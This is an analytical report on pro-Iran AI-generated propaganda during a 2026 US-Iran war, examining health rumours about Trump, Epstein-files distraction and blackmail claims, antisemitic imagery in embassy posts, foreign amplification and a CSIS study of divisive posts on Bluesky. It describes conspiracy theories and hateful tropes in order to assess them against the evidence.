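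PolitiFact found no evidence that Trump had been ill or in hospital. County police knew of no closures around the hospital, and streets in Washington were closed for a cherry blossom festival. A video of a motorcade with sirens, viewed 8.1 million times, came from Pittsburgh in July 2024, after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally. A picture of Trump struggling up some stairs, viewed a million times, had an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output. On 6 April Trump appeared at the White House Easter Egg Roll. Two weeks later Facebook pages spread an AI-made video of him at Walter Reed, which PolitiFact (2026) also rated false.

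The Easter fact-check names American commentators and anonymous users but no Iranian account. Iran-linked accounts may have helped spread the rumours, but nobody has shown that they started them. The strongest claims of the weekend also came from Americans, while the Iranian embassies were more restrained. Vin Gupta, a doctor and medical analyst for the news channel MS Now, wrote that the president was showing "all the signs of dementia", although no doctor has publicly diagnosed him with it.

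The White House quickly answered the domestic rumours. "Fear not! President Trump literally never stops working," one of its accounts wrote, according to Mediaite's *White House Addresses Trump Walter Reed Rumors on Social Media*. Communications director Steven Cheung said Trump was working "nonstop" in the Oval Office, and the administration added that he was busy with the rescue of an American airman shot down by Iran.

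The White House dismissed the whole Iranian campaign, saying that its propaganda "clearly has no basis in reality", according to To Vima. That claim is too broad, because Trump's own physician documented the bruise. A more detailed reply would have been awkward, since answering the jokes about sleeping would have meant publicly discussing how often Trump closes his eyes.

### Sweat, "L-O-S-E-R" and a gravestone

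The Lego videos mock Trump as fearful more than as ill. In several, he sweats while Iran launches its counterstrikes. In one that RTÉ describes, he stands on a chessboard in a king's crown, surrounded by soldiers, while the rapper blames him alone for sending them to the slaughter. Beads of sweat cover him, and then "L.O.S.E.R" rises out of smoking ash. The sweat, like the tears in the taco clip, represents fear, which a medical report could not confirm or refute.

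Pulse Uganda's *Iranian Embassy in Uganda joins world counterparts in trolling President Trump* (2026) reports that the embassy called Trump a "man-child", and according to Asianet Newsable, a Lego-style track about the shooting at a White House dinner called him "super fragile". The embassies portray Trump as a madman who might destroy a civilisation, while the Lego-style clips portray him as a coward who always backs down. These portraits do not fit together very well, but a viewer who watches one short clip at a time has little reason to notice.

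The harshest of these videos is "Khamenei again", at two minutes and 40 seconds. New Lines Magazine's *Slopaganda Comes of Age* describes Trump playing dice in a casino, then standing on a warship above a graveyard of sunken American vessels. He later sinks into a pile of Epstein files. "L-O-S-E-R" appears repeatedly, and a gravestone carries his name and the dates "1946–2026". The chessboard scene may come from the same video or another with the same refrain.

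The video uses the grave as a symbol of military defeat in the lyric "You crossed the ocean just to find your grave". It does not suggest that Trump is sick, and hardly anyone would take a toy gravestone for a death notice. Taken literally, the gravestone is false, because Trump, who was born in 1946, was alive and travelling in December 2026.

The image may also be a wish or a threat. Trump ordered the killing of Qasem Soleimani in 2020, and an earlier New Lines Magazine article describes how such acts gave Iran motives for revenge. The strikes of February 2026 added a much stronger one, and this video has Khamenei's name in its title. A fact-check would only test whether the image makes a false claim, so it would miss the possible threat, which is the most troubling thing about it.

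The gravestone's style and timing keep it from being a hoax. A realistic photograph of the same grave, posted as breaking news on 4 April when millions were reading that Trump might be in hospital, would have been a false report of his death.

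## The Epstein files: from public record to blackmail theory

The pro-Iran videos about Jeffrey Epstein rely on a public record of several million pages that hardly any viewer has read, whereas the jokes about Trump's health relied on things viewers could see. bne IntelliNews describes a "running fixation" on Epstein, and the makers used the subject to support claims ranging from well documented to baseless.

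### What the files are

Epstein was a financier who escaped federal prosecution in Florida by pleading guilty to a state charge of soliciting prostitution from a minor. He died in jail in 2019. His confidante Ghislaine Maxwell is serving 20 years for helping him abuse underage girls. The files are the government's records on both of them. The Department of Justice says the records come from the criminal cases in Florida and New York, several FBI investigations and the inquiries into Epstein's death.

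Trump promised in his 2024 campaign to release the Epstein files, but his administration did not do so, and Congress passed a law to force the release. The House voted 427 to 1 and the Senate agreed unanimously, according to JURIST's *Trump signs Epstein Files Transparency Act into law*. U.S. Congress' *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2025), which Trump signed on 19 November 2025, gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish all its unclassified records on the case. Officials could withhold victims' personal details, images of abuse and anything that would endanger an active investigation, but they could not withhold a record to spare a public figure embarrassment. The department missed the 19 December deadline, as WHYY's *Justice Department says it’s releasing 3 million pages* reports. It published most of the material on 30 January 2026, four weeks before the war, bringing the total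 to nearly 3.5 million pages.

Trump's name appears in the Epstein files. The first large batch, in December, contained relatively few references to him, according to ARY News' *Trump's Justice Department releases massive cache of Jeffrey Epstein files*, but CBS News' *DOJ releases huge set of Epstein files with many mentions of Trump* reports many in a later one. A mention means little by itself, as the title of Scripps News' *DOJ releases millions of Epstein records, many lacking context or corroboration* suggests. The law covers flight logs and travel records as well as evidence of crimes, and the Justice Department also included everything the public had sent to the FBI. The department warned that some submissions might be fake and called certain claims about Trump "unfounded and false", though it answers to Trump and is hardly neutral.

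Nobody has formally accused Trump of wrongdoing in connection with Epstein, and he denies knowing about the crimes. On 10 November 2026 the Republican-led House Oversight Committee published a report that criticised his administration for botching the release and said numerous witnesses had confirmed his "lack of involvement", according to Associated Press' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026). The committee's top Democrat, Robert Garcia, accuses the department of still withholding millions of pages. Skinner's *Short list of Republicans joining Thomas Massie to force Epstein files vote* (2026) reports that a bipartisan petition forced a House vote on a second release law a day after the committee's report.

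### A ladder of claims

The makers' claims range from fact to conspiracy theory. Trump did know Epstein, and *Trump Named in New Epstein Files Published by Justice Department* (Sutherland, 2025) includes a photograph of them together at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. The makers also claim that Trump attacked Iran to distract Americans from the files, an opinion about his motives that many American critics share. Nobody has produced evidence for their most extreme claim, that Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu used the files to blackmail Trump into war.

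Some of the jokes rely only on Trump's acquaintance with Epstein. In the clip with the rapping commander, Trump falls into a bullseye of Epstein files. The image presents the files as his weak spot but offers no theory of why the war began. Iran's embassies joked about the same connection after Trump demanded at Easter that Iran open the strait. The embassy in Zimbabwe replied, "We've lost the keys." The embassy in South Africa said the key was under the flowerpot, for friends only, and the embassy in Bulgaria added, "Epstein's friends need keys." Sikora and Bodnar cite this as an example of the accounts setting up jokes for one another.

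Other videos accuse Trump of a crime. One by Explosive Media depicts him, in 404 Media's words, as a "war hungry pedophile". Viewers can see that the plastic figure is a cartoon, but the accusation is about a real person, and no charge or official finding supports it.

The campaign's first video, from the state-run institute Revayat-e Fath, fits the distraction claim. Mediaite's *Iran Trolls Trump and Netanyahu with AI-Generated Video Referencing Epstein Files* describes a toy Trump sitting with Netanyahu and the devil, looking through a folder marked "Jeffrey Epstein File". Trump weeps, then pulls out a big red button and pounds it. An American missile crosses the sky, and the film cuts to a school class in session before the screen goes black. Nobody in these scenes explains why Trump presses the button, but the makers show the folder before the missile and leave viewers to assume that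 one caused the other. The classroom recalls Minab, so the makers also blame the files for the deaths of the schoolchildren. The video stops short of alleging blackmail, since Netanyahu does not threaten Trump in the scenes Mediaite describes.

### Was the war a distraction?

Americans were making the same argument. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who had fought Trump over the files, wrote that bombing a distant country "won't make the Epstein files disappear". Posters in Washington renamed the American operation from "Epic Fury" to "Operation Epstein Fury". The White House called the idea "ridiculous", according to L'Unione Sarda's *Growing suspicion that the Iran war is a distraction*.

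The argument works only if the files were hurting Trump in late February and he expected a war to push them out of the news. It also requires that, without that expectation, he would not have attacked or would have attacked at another time.

There is good evidence that the files were a problem for Trump. Congress had overridden his objections, and the largest release was only a month old when the war began. But those pages were already public, so a war could at most distract people from them.

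Trump could plausibly have expected the war to distract from the Epstein files, since wars dominate the news, but this is a claim about what he was thinking. If that was his plan, it worked badly, though its failure does not show that he had no such plan. Attorney General Pam Bondi lost her job in April, partly because of how she had handled the files. Candidates and their allies in both parties aired more than 350 different advertisements mentioning Epstein between Labor Day and the November midterms, according to the Associated Press.

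The last premise is the weakest, because there are other documented reasons for the war. In June 2025, five months before the files law, the United States and Israel had already attacked Iran's nuclear programme, an attack that the Alliance for Securing Democracy recorded at the time. Trump was evidently willing to bomb Iran without the pressure that the law later put on him. The US government also said in 2026 that Iran posed a nuclear threat, a claim that Chinese state media mocked in cartoons, according to Graphika (2026), a company that analyses online content. Joe Kent, who resigned as director of the National Counterterrorism Center in protest at the war, blamed pressure from Israel and its American lobby. His account is disputed, but it comes from a senior official and explains the war without Epstein. These reasons don't refute the distraction claim, since Trump could have had several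 motives, but they do mean that timing alone cannot establish it.

Better evidence for the claim would be notes, messages or sworn testimony from before 28 February in which officials discussed the files while deciding whether or when to strike. A sudden change in the attack date after damaging news about Epstein, with no military reason, would also support it. War plans that fixed the date before the January release would count against it.

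Polls cannot fill this gap, although supporters of the claim often cite one. Data for Progress surveyed 1,272 likely voters from 6 to 8 March, and 52% agreed that Trump had started the war at least in part as a distraction, while 40% disagreed. Zeteo's *Most Americans Believe Trump Launched Iran War to Cover Up Epstein Scandal* reports the survey, which Zeteo and Drop Site News paid for. "At least in part" includes people who think the files were a minor consideration. Explosive Media switched to English Lego videos only on 7 March, and the embassies' best-known Epstein videos came in April, so neither can have created a suspicion that half the voters already held.

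The administration's failure to explain the war probably added to the suspicion. In a CBS News/YouGov survey from 17 to 20 March, 66% called it a war of choice, and The Daily Beast (2026) reports broad confusion about the war's aims. Before the fighting began, a third of respondents to the University of Maryland Critical Issues Poll did not know whose interests a war with Iran would serve.

### Netanyahu and the tapes

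Two videos that embassies shared in April go furthest, showing Netanyahu blackmailing Trump. The embassy in Bulgaria posted one on 16 April in which Netanyahu holds the Epstein files and makes Trump dance on command. Trump says, "I cannot do this anymore," then wades through red liquid in a "Graveyard of Americans in Iran". The other, a horror clip, was shared by the embassy in Tajikistan on 14 April. Epstein's head hovers over Trump's shoulder and tells him, "We've been bonded since the '90s." Epstein then takes over Trump's body, calls "Bibi", Netanyahu's nickname, and promises him "everything". In the clip, Netanyahu has "tapes" that could ruin Trump. EBU, which describes both videos, says twice that they show the blackmail without evidence.

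The Tajik embassy's clip appears to be the Venom video that Sikora and Bodnar mention. "Since the '90s" refers to a real acquaintance, which the word "bonded" in the same line turns into possession. A viewer who knows that the acquaintance was real may be less inclined to question the rest.

Proving blackmail would require evidence that compromising material about Trump exists, that Netanyahu has it, that he threatened to use it and that Trump went to war because of the threat. The Epstein files, used as a prop in the dancing video, would also make a weak threat because Trump's own Justice Department held them and published most of them. Netanyahu could not threaten to reveal what was already online, and any pages still secret were in American hands. A theory based on secret tapes avoids this problem, but it no longer rests on the public record that made the story sound credible.

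The distraction and blackmail claims also need separate evidence. The distraction claim is that Trump chose war to protect himself, while the blackmail claim is that Netanyahu forced him into it. Proof that Trump wanted a distraction would not show that anyone was blackmailing him.

The idea that a foreign government was behind Epstein was already familiar before the makers used it. In the University of Maryland Critical Issues Poll (2026), conducted shortly before the war, respondents were asked whether Epstein had most likely been connected to a foreign intelligence service. 18% said no and 42% did not know, leaving about 40% who gave some version of yes. Such a connection would give a foreign government a way to obtain tapes, but it would not show that any exist. The portrayal of Netanyahu as the puppet master also draws on much older antisemitic imagery.

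Both videos came from meme accounts, and by sharing them the embassies attached a government's name to the accounts' theory. The dancing video carries the logo of Mujtaba Arts, a self-described "AI visual Artist". The other comes from TheForbiddenClothes, an account that sells merchandise with its artwork and recently posted that the moon landing was faked.

Iranian officials also made claims about Epstein that were not satire. Shortly before his death, Ali Larijani, the country's security chief, warned on X in March that members of Epstein's network were plotting a 9/11-style attack to blame on Iran. State media spread the warning, and users who replied added that Israel would carry out the attack, according to Graphika. The theme served a domestic audience as well. *In an asymmetrical war, Iran seeks an edge with its information war* (Myers, Hsu and Thompson, 2026) includes a photograph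 of a billboard in central Tehran in March that combined missiles with references to Israel and Epstein.

### Why the theme appeals to left and right

For many on the left, the files are about rich men escaping justice. Iranian state media attacked an "Epstein class", but Zeteo points out that Democratic politicians such as Senator Jon Ossoff and Representative Ro Khanna used the term first. The analyst Kelsey Atherton told 404 Media that the Iranian material could charitably be read as an appeal to class war.

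On the right, the files fit a long-standing suspicion that a hidden elite protects its own. Trump had encouraged voters who shared this suspicion by promising disclosure, so when his administration stalled, he looked like part of the cover-up. Massie and three other Republicans signed the November petition alongside the Democrats. A disappointed Trump voter and a socialist can enjoy the same Epstein joke for different reasons. Such overlap is rare in American politics and useful to anyone trying to weaken support for a war.

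Support for the distraction claim differs much more by party. In the Data for Progress survey, 81% of Democrats agreed with it, compared with about a quarter of Republicans. The Republican share still matters because the president was from their own party and his war was in its second week.

Atherton also notes that the videos connect the victims at Minab with Epstein's. Both stories are about girls harmed by powerful men, and the makers can redirect a viewer's anger from one to the other without showing any factual link.

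### Russian and Chinese amplification

By 5 March, pro-China accounts on X, one with 248,000 followers, were sharing memes that said the attack was meant to distract from the files, according to Graphika. On 13 March Graphika reported that Chinese state outlets were posting cartoons with the same message. Accounts that it associates with Russian and Chinese state influence also repeated Larijani's warning. The Russian state broadcaster RT shared an AI-made video, described by 404 Media, that places General Soleimani among child victims. It shows people looking up at the sky, including a boy in Hiroshima, a schoolgirl in Minab, a little girl on Epstein's island and, finally, Soleimani.

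Myers and colleagues report that Russian and Chinese operations at times worked with Iran's "in a seemingly coordinated fashion." Graphika described to them a chain in which Iranian state television airs a misleading story, influencers turn it into AI-made media, and Russian- and Chinese-linked bots spread it. The three governments may not have coordinated, since all of them opposed the war and had the same reason to repeat a damaging story that Americans had already written. Iran has also adapted the established Russian method of amplifying social divisions, according to CSIS's *Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars*.

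Foreign accounts appear to have joined a large American conversation. Zeteo reports that the Anti-Defamation League, which called the "Epstein Fury" slogan antisemitic, counted more than 90,000 mentions of it by roughly 60,000 accounts. An average of about one and a half mentions per account looks more like many people picking up a slogan than a small network repeating it, though it does not show who used the slogan first.

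*How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), examines one such network of 23 accounts on X. In the first month of the war, about 200 of its posts mentioned Epstein and drew 17.7 million views, roughly 2% of the network's 772 million total. One of the most popular purported to show the hacker group Anonymous promising to release the full files. Iranian embassies and a Russian diplomat shared other posts from the network, but ISD found no further evidence that a state was behind it. ISD also could not tell whether the operators wanted to help Iran or to make money.

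## Israel, "America First" and antisemitic imagery

The blackmail clips make an extreme version of a more common charge in the pro-Iran videos, that Trump was fighting Israel's war at Americans' expense. The Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima sums up the message as "Trump is Israel First, not America First". An American can believe this without being prejudiced against Jews, but some of the clips express it through images that antisemites have used for generations. The Journal calls the memes "often, antisemitic".

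### From MAGA to MIGA

"America First" was Trump's promise to put American interests ahead of foreign commitments. One Lego-style rap with the refrain "L.O.S.E.R." accuses him of breaking it by changing his slogan "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) to "Make Israel Great Again" (MIGA). Trump himself had written "MIGA" in June 2025 to mean "Make Iran Great Again" while musing about regime change in Tehran.

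The phrase "Israel First" was also American. Marjorie Taylor Greene said on *The Megyn Kelly Show* that MAGA "was supposed to be America first, not Israel first", according to AlterNet's *Stunning new White House video shocks critics*. Bajoghli told the Journal that the makers were using conversations already under way on the left and the right. An expert quoted by Common Dreams (2026), a progressive outlet, similarly attributed the videos' spread to "points of disaffection in the United States".

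The Journal says the propaganda aims to divide Trump from his MAGA base and to drive a wedge between the United States and Israel. A voter who feels betrayed by Trump may still like Israel, however, and one who turns against Israel may decide that Trump was misled and forgive him. The makers sometimes mix the two aims. RTÉ reports that right after the rapper in the chessboard video blames Trump alone, the video cuts to an angry Netanyahu thumping his fists, with the lyric "bleeding for your puppet while you shaking in your suite". The rapper could be addressing Trump, which would make Netanyahu the puppet, or Netanyahu, which would make Trump the puppet and undercut the claim that Trump alone is to blame.

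### American opinion of Israel in 2026

Israel was losing support among Americans before the war began. In February, 41% sympathised more with the Palestinians and 36% with the Israelis, according to Gallup's *Israelis No Longer Ahead in Americans' Middle East Sympathies* (2026). The gap was not statistically significant, but the Israelis had held a double-digit lead every year from 2001 to 2025. Republicans still sided with the Israelis by 70% to 13%, but the share with a favourable view of Israel had fallen 15 points in a year, to 69%.

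Republicans are divided over Israel largely by age. In late March, Republicans and independents who lean Republican viewed Israel favourably by 58% to 41%, according to Pew Research Center's *Negative views of Israel, Netanyahu continue to rise among Americans* (2026), but 57% of those under 50 viewed it unfavourably. Republicans overall split 45% to 44% on whether they had confidence in Netanyahu. Far more had confidence in Trump's handling of relations with Israel, but the share was 93% among those aged 65 and over and 52% among those under 30.

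Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of Israelis have grown increasingly negative* (2026) reports that in a May survey, 52% of Americans viewed the Israeli people favourably, but only 32% viewed the Israeli government favourably. Many Americans evidently distinguish between the two, so dislike of Netanyahu's government is poor evidence of dislike of Israelis, let alone of Jews.

Most voters also agreed with a mild form of the "Israel First" message. In a March survey by Data for Progress, 56% said the war benefited Israel more and 29% said it benefited the United States more, according to Daily Sabah's *Most Americans oppose Iran war, see greater benefit for Israel* (2026). The IMEU Policy Project, which campaigns for the Palestinians, was one of the groups that commissioned the survey (*New Poll*). The result is not evidence of who decided to attack, since a country can benefit from a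 war it did not cause.

Most Republicans supported the war despite some doubts within the party about Israel. A J.L. Partners survey of 1,018 likely Republican voters on 17 and 18 March found 83% in favour and 9% opposed, according to Jewish Insider's *Republican voters embrace Trump on Israel and Iran, reject Tucker Carlson* (2026). In a May Politico poll, Trump voters who identified with MAGA were more likely than his other voters to back the Israeli government, as Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle's *Two polls find growing split among Republicans over support for Israel* reports. The MIGA pun was therefore probably least persuasive to the MAGA supporters it mocked, while younger Republicans and Trump voters outside MAGA were more likely to agree with it.

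### Influence and secret control

A government can serve an ally's interests at its own people's expense, and accusing it of doing so is an ordinary political argument. It concerns particular people and decisions, and evidence can count against it. For example, The New York Times reported that Netanyahu had convinced Trump to launch the war. According to Awesome Capital's *Israel's Ambassador to U.S. refutes report on Netanyahu* (2026), Israel's ambassador in Washington, Yechiel Leiter, disputed the newspaper's account of what happened at a meeting, saying that much of the article "simply isn't true" and that he, unlike the reporters, had been in the room.

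In the antisemitic myth, Jews secretly run governments, and the statesmen who appear to decide only carry out their orders. No record of a meeting could convince believers otherwise, because they expect the control to be hidden.

The best-known definition of antisemitism is the one the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted in 2016. It describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews", and its examples include the myth that Jews control governments, the use of classic antisemitic images to portray Israel or Israelis, and comparisons of Israeli policy to that of the Nazis. Under the definition, criticism of Israel similar to that made of any other country is not antisemitic.

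Scholars dispute this definition, partly because they fear that governments will use it to punish political speech about Israel. In 2021 a group of them published an alternative, the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism. Under the declaration, comparing Israel with other historical cases is not antisemitic in itself, even if the comparison is contentious. But under both definitions, it is antisemitic to imagine a Jewish "hidden hand" behind governments or to apply the old stereotypes to Israel.

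### Toys, puppets and masks

On 14 April, Iran's embassy in The Hague shared a *Toy Story* parody with Netanyahu as the boy and Trump as his doll. "You are my favorite toy," the boy says. "You do everything I say." The caption, reproduced by EurAsian Times, calls it a "New MAGA Toy Story" and says "America First" looks more like Israel coming first.

The Journal calls the clip "a modern spin on an antisemitic trope". The problem is the picture and the word "everything", which turn influence into a Jewish leader's complete control of an American president. The caption alone would not deserve that description, since Greene said much the same. In the embassy's defence, Netanyahu appears as himself, an ally fighting the same war, and gives his orders openly. People also use the image for leaders who are not Jewish, as when Hillary Clinton said in a 2016 debate that Vladimir Putin wanted Trump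 as a puppet.

The clip is a borderline case, but it is harder to excuse because the embassy represents Iran, which has sponsored Holocaust cartoon contests. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, mentions these contests in *The Islamic Republic of Iran's Embassy Accounts Post Hitler Comparisons* (2026).

Two days later the embassy in South Africa shared a video called "Puppet Strings" and praised it as a "Masterpiece by PersiaBoi", one of the smaller makers of Lego-style videos. IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions* (2026) reproduces the post, which does not identify the puppet or the puppeteer. The Journal mentions Lego-style clips in which Netanyahu pulls America's strings. This video may be one of them, but the title alone is not enough to tell.

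The ADL describes a clearer puppet clip, which Iran's consulate in Mazar-e Sharif, Afghanistan, posted on 18 April. In the 12-second edit of Disney's *Pinocchio*, the woodcarver Geppetto, overlaid with an Israeli flag, pulls the strings of a puppet in the Stars and Stripes while a cat labelled "MAGA" watches. The flags stand for states, so a defender could call this a crude cartoon about an unequal alliance. But it goes further than the *Toy Story* clip by portraying a whole country as the puppet, rather than one president.

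On 16 April, the embassy in Zimbabwe came closer to the antisemitic myth of secret control. Its 45-second video shows Trump presiding over a military command centre, then reveals that he has been Netanyahu in a Trump mask all along, with no real Trump present. The closing text reads "Behind the mask... it was always Israel."

The embassy in South Africa posted the least defensible image earlier in April and then deleted it. The image shows a rat in a kippah, the Jewish skullcap, riding a bald eagle, with the caption "Who holds the reins?" A kippah is a symbol of Judaism rather than of the Israeli government, and Nazi propagandists portrayed Jews as rats. ADL also cites a finding by ISD that accounts in a pro-Iran network shared AI-made pictures of Orthodox Jews leading American soldiers to war. Because these images depict Jews in general rather than Israeli politicians, they cannot be explained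 as criticism of Netanyahu.

One of ADL's other examples is less convincing. On 15 April the embassy in Tajikistan posted a television scene in which a villain menaces a weaker man, captioned "Netanyahu to Trump when he wants to pull out of Iran." ADL considers this another case of the "Jewish Control" trope, but allies do put pressure on each other, and the joke would work with any two leaders. A cartoonist could illustrate the New York Times report with a picture of Netanyahu bullying Trump without being antisemitic.

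### Satan, blood and Hitler

According to EBU, the Iranian videos often show Trump and Netanyahu taking orders from the devil, while Iran's leaders appear in heavenly light. For centuries, Christians accused Jews of serving the devil, so the image has an antisemitic history when applied to a Jewish leader. But Iran's rulers have called the United States the "Great Satan" since the revolution, and that anti-American language seems the likelier source for scenes where the devil commands both men.

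Kantz Feder notes that crowds at February's state-organised rallies burned effigies of Baal bearing a Star of David. The star appears on Israel's flag, but it is also a symbol of Judaism, so putting it on a demon extends the accusation to Jews in general.

Kelsey Atherton objected to the videos regardless of whether the devil in them favours Netanyahu, telling 404 Media that they contain "a cartoonish antisemitism" that attributes the two leaders' ordinary hawkishness to "a sinister and supernatural evil". Atherton's less charitable reading was that the campaign used antisemitism to make American soldiers quit and to weaken support for the war at home.

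Explosive Media's representative told the BBC, "Our videos are not antisemitic; our videos are anti-Zionist." He defended a depiction of Netanyahu drinking blood as a way to highlight "atrocities committed by him".

This is a weak defence. Anti-Zionism is opposition to Israel as a Jewish state, and a video expressing it can still use antisemitic imagery. Drinking blood recalls the blood libel, the medieval accusation that Jews murdered Christian children for their blood. The IHRA definition of antisemitism gives the libel as an example of classic antisemitic imagery. The makers had other ways to blame a leader for deaths. 404 Media mentions Iranian videos of Trump drowning in a river of blood, an image with no such history. The representative may not have had the libel in mind, but a viewer who knows it will recognise it.

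The two definitions differ most on comparisons to Hitler. On 15 April, Iran's embassy in Indonesia posted an AI-made picture of Netanyahu in a train carriage, with Hitler as his reflection in the window. Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group, says such comparisons match the IHRA examples, and notes that banners in Tehran had already shown Netanyahu in a Nazi-style uniform. Under the Jerusalem Declaration, someone could defend the picture as a political comparison that is offensive but not antisemitic.

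The embassy in South Africa went further the same day, posting an image comparing the two men with the caption "Of course, this comparison is an insult to Hitler." The caption presents Hitler as the better man, which belittles the murder of six million Jews and adds nothing to criticism of Israeli policy. The post had 1.9 million views by that afternoon, according to the ADL.

### How much of the material is antisemitic

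The charge applies to only part of the campaign. EurAsian Times describes several clips that do not appear to feature any Israeli or Jewish figure. Iran's embassy in Ghana shared one on 1 May about a botched American rescue mission, and two days later the embassy in Sweden shared an animation about Neda Salimi, an Iranian nurse who saved newborns from a bombed hospital.

Sources differ on how common such imagery is. The Journal says "often", and HonestReporting (2026), a pro-Israel media monitor, lists tropes of Jewish control among the videos' main themes. RRM Canada says that Explosive Media's operation mainly criticises Trump and targets Israel only "occasionally". These statements conflict less than they seem to, because RRM Canada was describing one producer's targets, and a video that targets Trump can still show Netanyahu pulling his strings. ADL chose its examples from diplomatic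 accounts because they were offensive, so they show that such posts exist but not that they were typical.

A proper count would need a complete list of posts from named accounts between fixed dates. It would include deleted posts, such as the rat post, and count reshared copies as one video. At least two people would independently classify each post, including its lyrics and caption. They would record separately whether Netanyahu appears, whether he controls anyone, whether the control is secret, and whether the maker uses Jewish symbols, blood, the devil or Hitler. Researchers could then apply both definitions and see how much the total changes. They would also need to add up the views, because a few antisemitic posts could account for a large share of what people saw.

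## Pressing on American divisions: what it means and how it was measured

Americans were already arguing about Israel and the Epstein files when pro-Iran video makers took up both subjects. Many analysts think the makers wanted to make such arguments worse. *Lego Propaganda* (Tabriz, 2026) cites the political expert Alex Goldenberg, who says Iran's strategy is to find "fault lines" in American debate and widen them. In the same article, Darren Linvill, who directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, says Iran has moved on from its earlier media strategies and now puts its full effort into exploiting American grievances. Fortune (2026) also mentions memes about smaller disputes, such as infighting in Trump's MAGA base and Pete Hegseth's fiery confirmation hearing.

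### Division, persuasion and shared interests

Dividing an audience means setting its members against one another, or against their leaders, so that they find it harder to act together. A government can do this without becoming more popular, because an American who decides that Trump has betrayed his voters may still despise Iran's rulers.

Pressing on American divisions differs from persuading people that Iran is right, which succeeds only if they think better of Iran or its cause. It also differs from appealing to shared interests by arguing that the war hurts both Americans and Iranians. That appeal doesn't depend on disagreement among Americans and would work best if they all agreed.

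A two-minute video about the price of petrol can serve any or all of these aims. It can appeal to an interest ("The war is costing you money"), divide ("Trump is making you pay to protect his friends") or try to persuade ("Iran closed the strait because America attacked it").

Analysts do not always distinguish between these aims. Jessica Brandt, who used to lead the US intelligence community's work against foreign influence, writes in her Council on Foreign Relations article that Iran wants to undercut American soft power abroad and "deepen reticence for military action". A public united against the war would serve that purpose better than a divided one. The propaganda historian Nicholas Cull makes a more modest claim in the Gateway Journalism Review, that the videos embarrass the administration by "keeping certain arguments in play". On this view, the makers only need people to keep arguing,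 and do not have to win the argument or even make it angrier.

The protests over Gaza offer a precedent. According to the University of Melbourne's *AI propaganda memes are the unexpected frontline of Trump's war with Iran*, Iran spent years encouraging young Western protesters towards a goal they shared, weakening Western ties to Israel, without needing them to want an Islamic republic.

### The Bluesky study

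Jose Macias and Nico Vacca of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried to measure whether divisive messages spread further than others. They chose Bluesky, a social network similar to X, because it gives researchers free access to its data.

CSIS says the researchers searched Bluesky's Discover feed for accounts that behaved like those in earlier research on Iranian operations. They looked for bot-like posting, bursts of activity, sudden changes of subject and links to Iranian websites that the US Department of Justice had flagged. They chose 19 accounts and collected their 9,012 posts and reposts from 28 February to 31 March 2026. They used BERTopic to group the posts by topic and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to identify their storylines, then merged the resulting ten clusters into three themes.

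| Theme | Average reposts | Average likes | Average replies | Adjusted difference in reposts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's military and leaders as victims and victors | 45 | 138 | about 7 | about 35% fewer |
| Israel's war of choice | 54 | 142 | about 7 | about 20% more |
| Divisions in the United States and among its allies | 150 | 470 | 28 | about 41% more |

The divisive posts made up 23% of the total. On average, people reposted them nearly three times as often as the posts about Israel.

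The last column comes from a regression, which estimates how the number of reposts varies with one feature of a post when the other measured features stay the same. If a post on some other subject gets 100 reposts, the estimate for a comparable post is about 65 if it is about Iran's military and leaders, 120 if it blames Israel and 141 if it is divisive. These associations do not prove that the theme caused the difference.

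If all three percentages use the same baseline, as the study's description suggests, the divisive posts led the Israel posts by less than a fifth after adjustment, so something besides the theme must explain much of the gap between the averages. Video is unlikely to explain it. Posts with video did better overall, but only 26% of the divisive posts had one, compared with 30% of the Israel posts and nearly 40% of those about Iran's military. A few very popular posts may have raised the divisive posts' average. Tone may also have mattered, since negative posts spread further than positive ones, although toxic language was associated with fewer reposts.

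Posts on the military theme, which praised Iran's strength or defended its cause, did worse than the baseline, while criticism of the American and Israeli governments did better. Persuading people that Iran was right seems to have been the hardest of the three aims, at least on Bluesky.

### Why reposts do not prove division

CSIS does not attribute the accounts to the Iranian state, the IRGC or any coordinated operation. It chose them because they resembled accounts in earlier studies, partly in the storylines they shared. Those studies had linked Iranian operations to anti-Israel, pro-Palestinian and anti-Trump messages, which many Americans also post. An American who opposed the war and posted about it all day could have met several of the selection criteria. The study keeps the accounts anonymous, so outsiders cannot check whether it included such people.

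The 19 accounts also wrote only about 58% of the posts and reposted the rest from other people. People tend to repost what is already popular. If an American comedian's attack on Trump had thousands of reposts before a suspect account shared it, those reposts don't measure the suspect account's skill.

The study's figures suggest this could be a serious problem. About 2,070 divisive posts averaged 150 reposts each, or roughly 310,000 in total. In a separate analysis of who reposted whom, the five most reposted of the 19 accounts drew about 17,500 reposts combined, across all themes. The two analyses may count reposts differently, but the gap is large enough to suspect that much of the divisive theme's success came from other people's posts. Comparing only posts the 19 accounts wrote themselves would be a fairer test.

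About half of Bluesky's web traffic came from the United States in July 2025, and its American users lean heavily to the left. A post that blames Trump for the war does little to divide people who nearly all oppose him, and they may repost it because they agree. CSIS found that the accounts' posts circulated mainly within 15 separate communities that had few ties to other users, so there is little sign that the posts set opposing camps against each other. To measure division, researchers would have to ask Trump's supporters and opponents how they feel about one another before and after seeing such posts.

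The study is therefore reasonable evidence that criticism of American leaders spread well among one group of users in the war's first month. It does not show that Iran was behind the criticism or that the criticism divided anyone. It also provides little information about the Lego videos and embassy jokes, which people mostly saw on other platforms.

### Prices, religion and old wars

Some of the posts that CSIS counts as divisive are closer to appeals to interests that Republicans and Democrats can share. They include complaints about the cost of fuel and food, and contrasts between war spending and spending on healthcare or SNAP, the federal programme that helps poor Americans buy groceries. The fighting did drive up energy prices, and Word In Black notes that inflation was already squeezing working-class Americans.

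Complaints about petrol prices become divisive when they blame someone in the United States. CSIS mentions posts suggesting that Trump's son Barron had bought oil futures shortly before the war, which it classes as disinformation. The story implies that the president's family profited from a general hardship, and it leaves out Iran's closure of the strait, which also contributed to the price of petrol.

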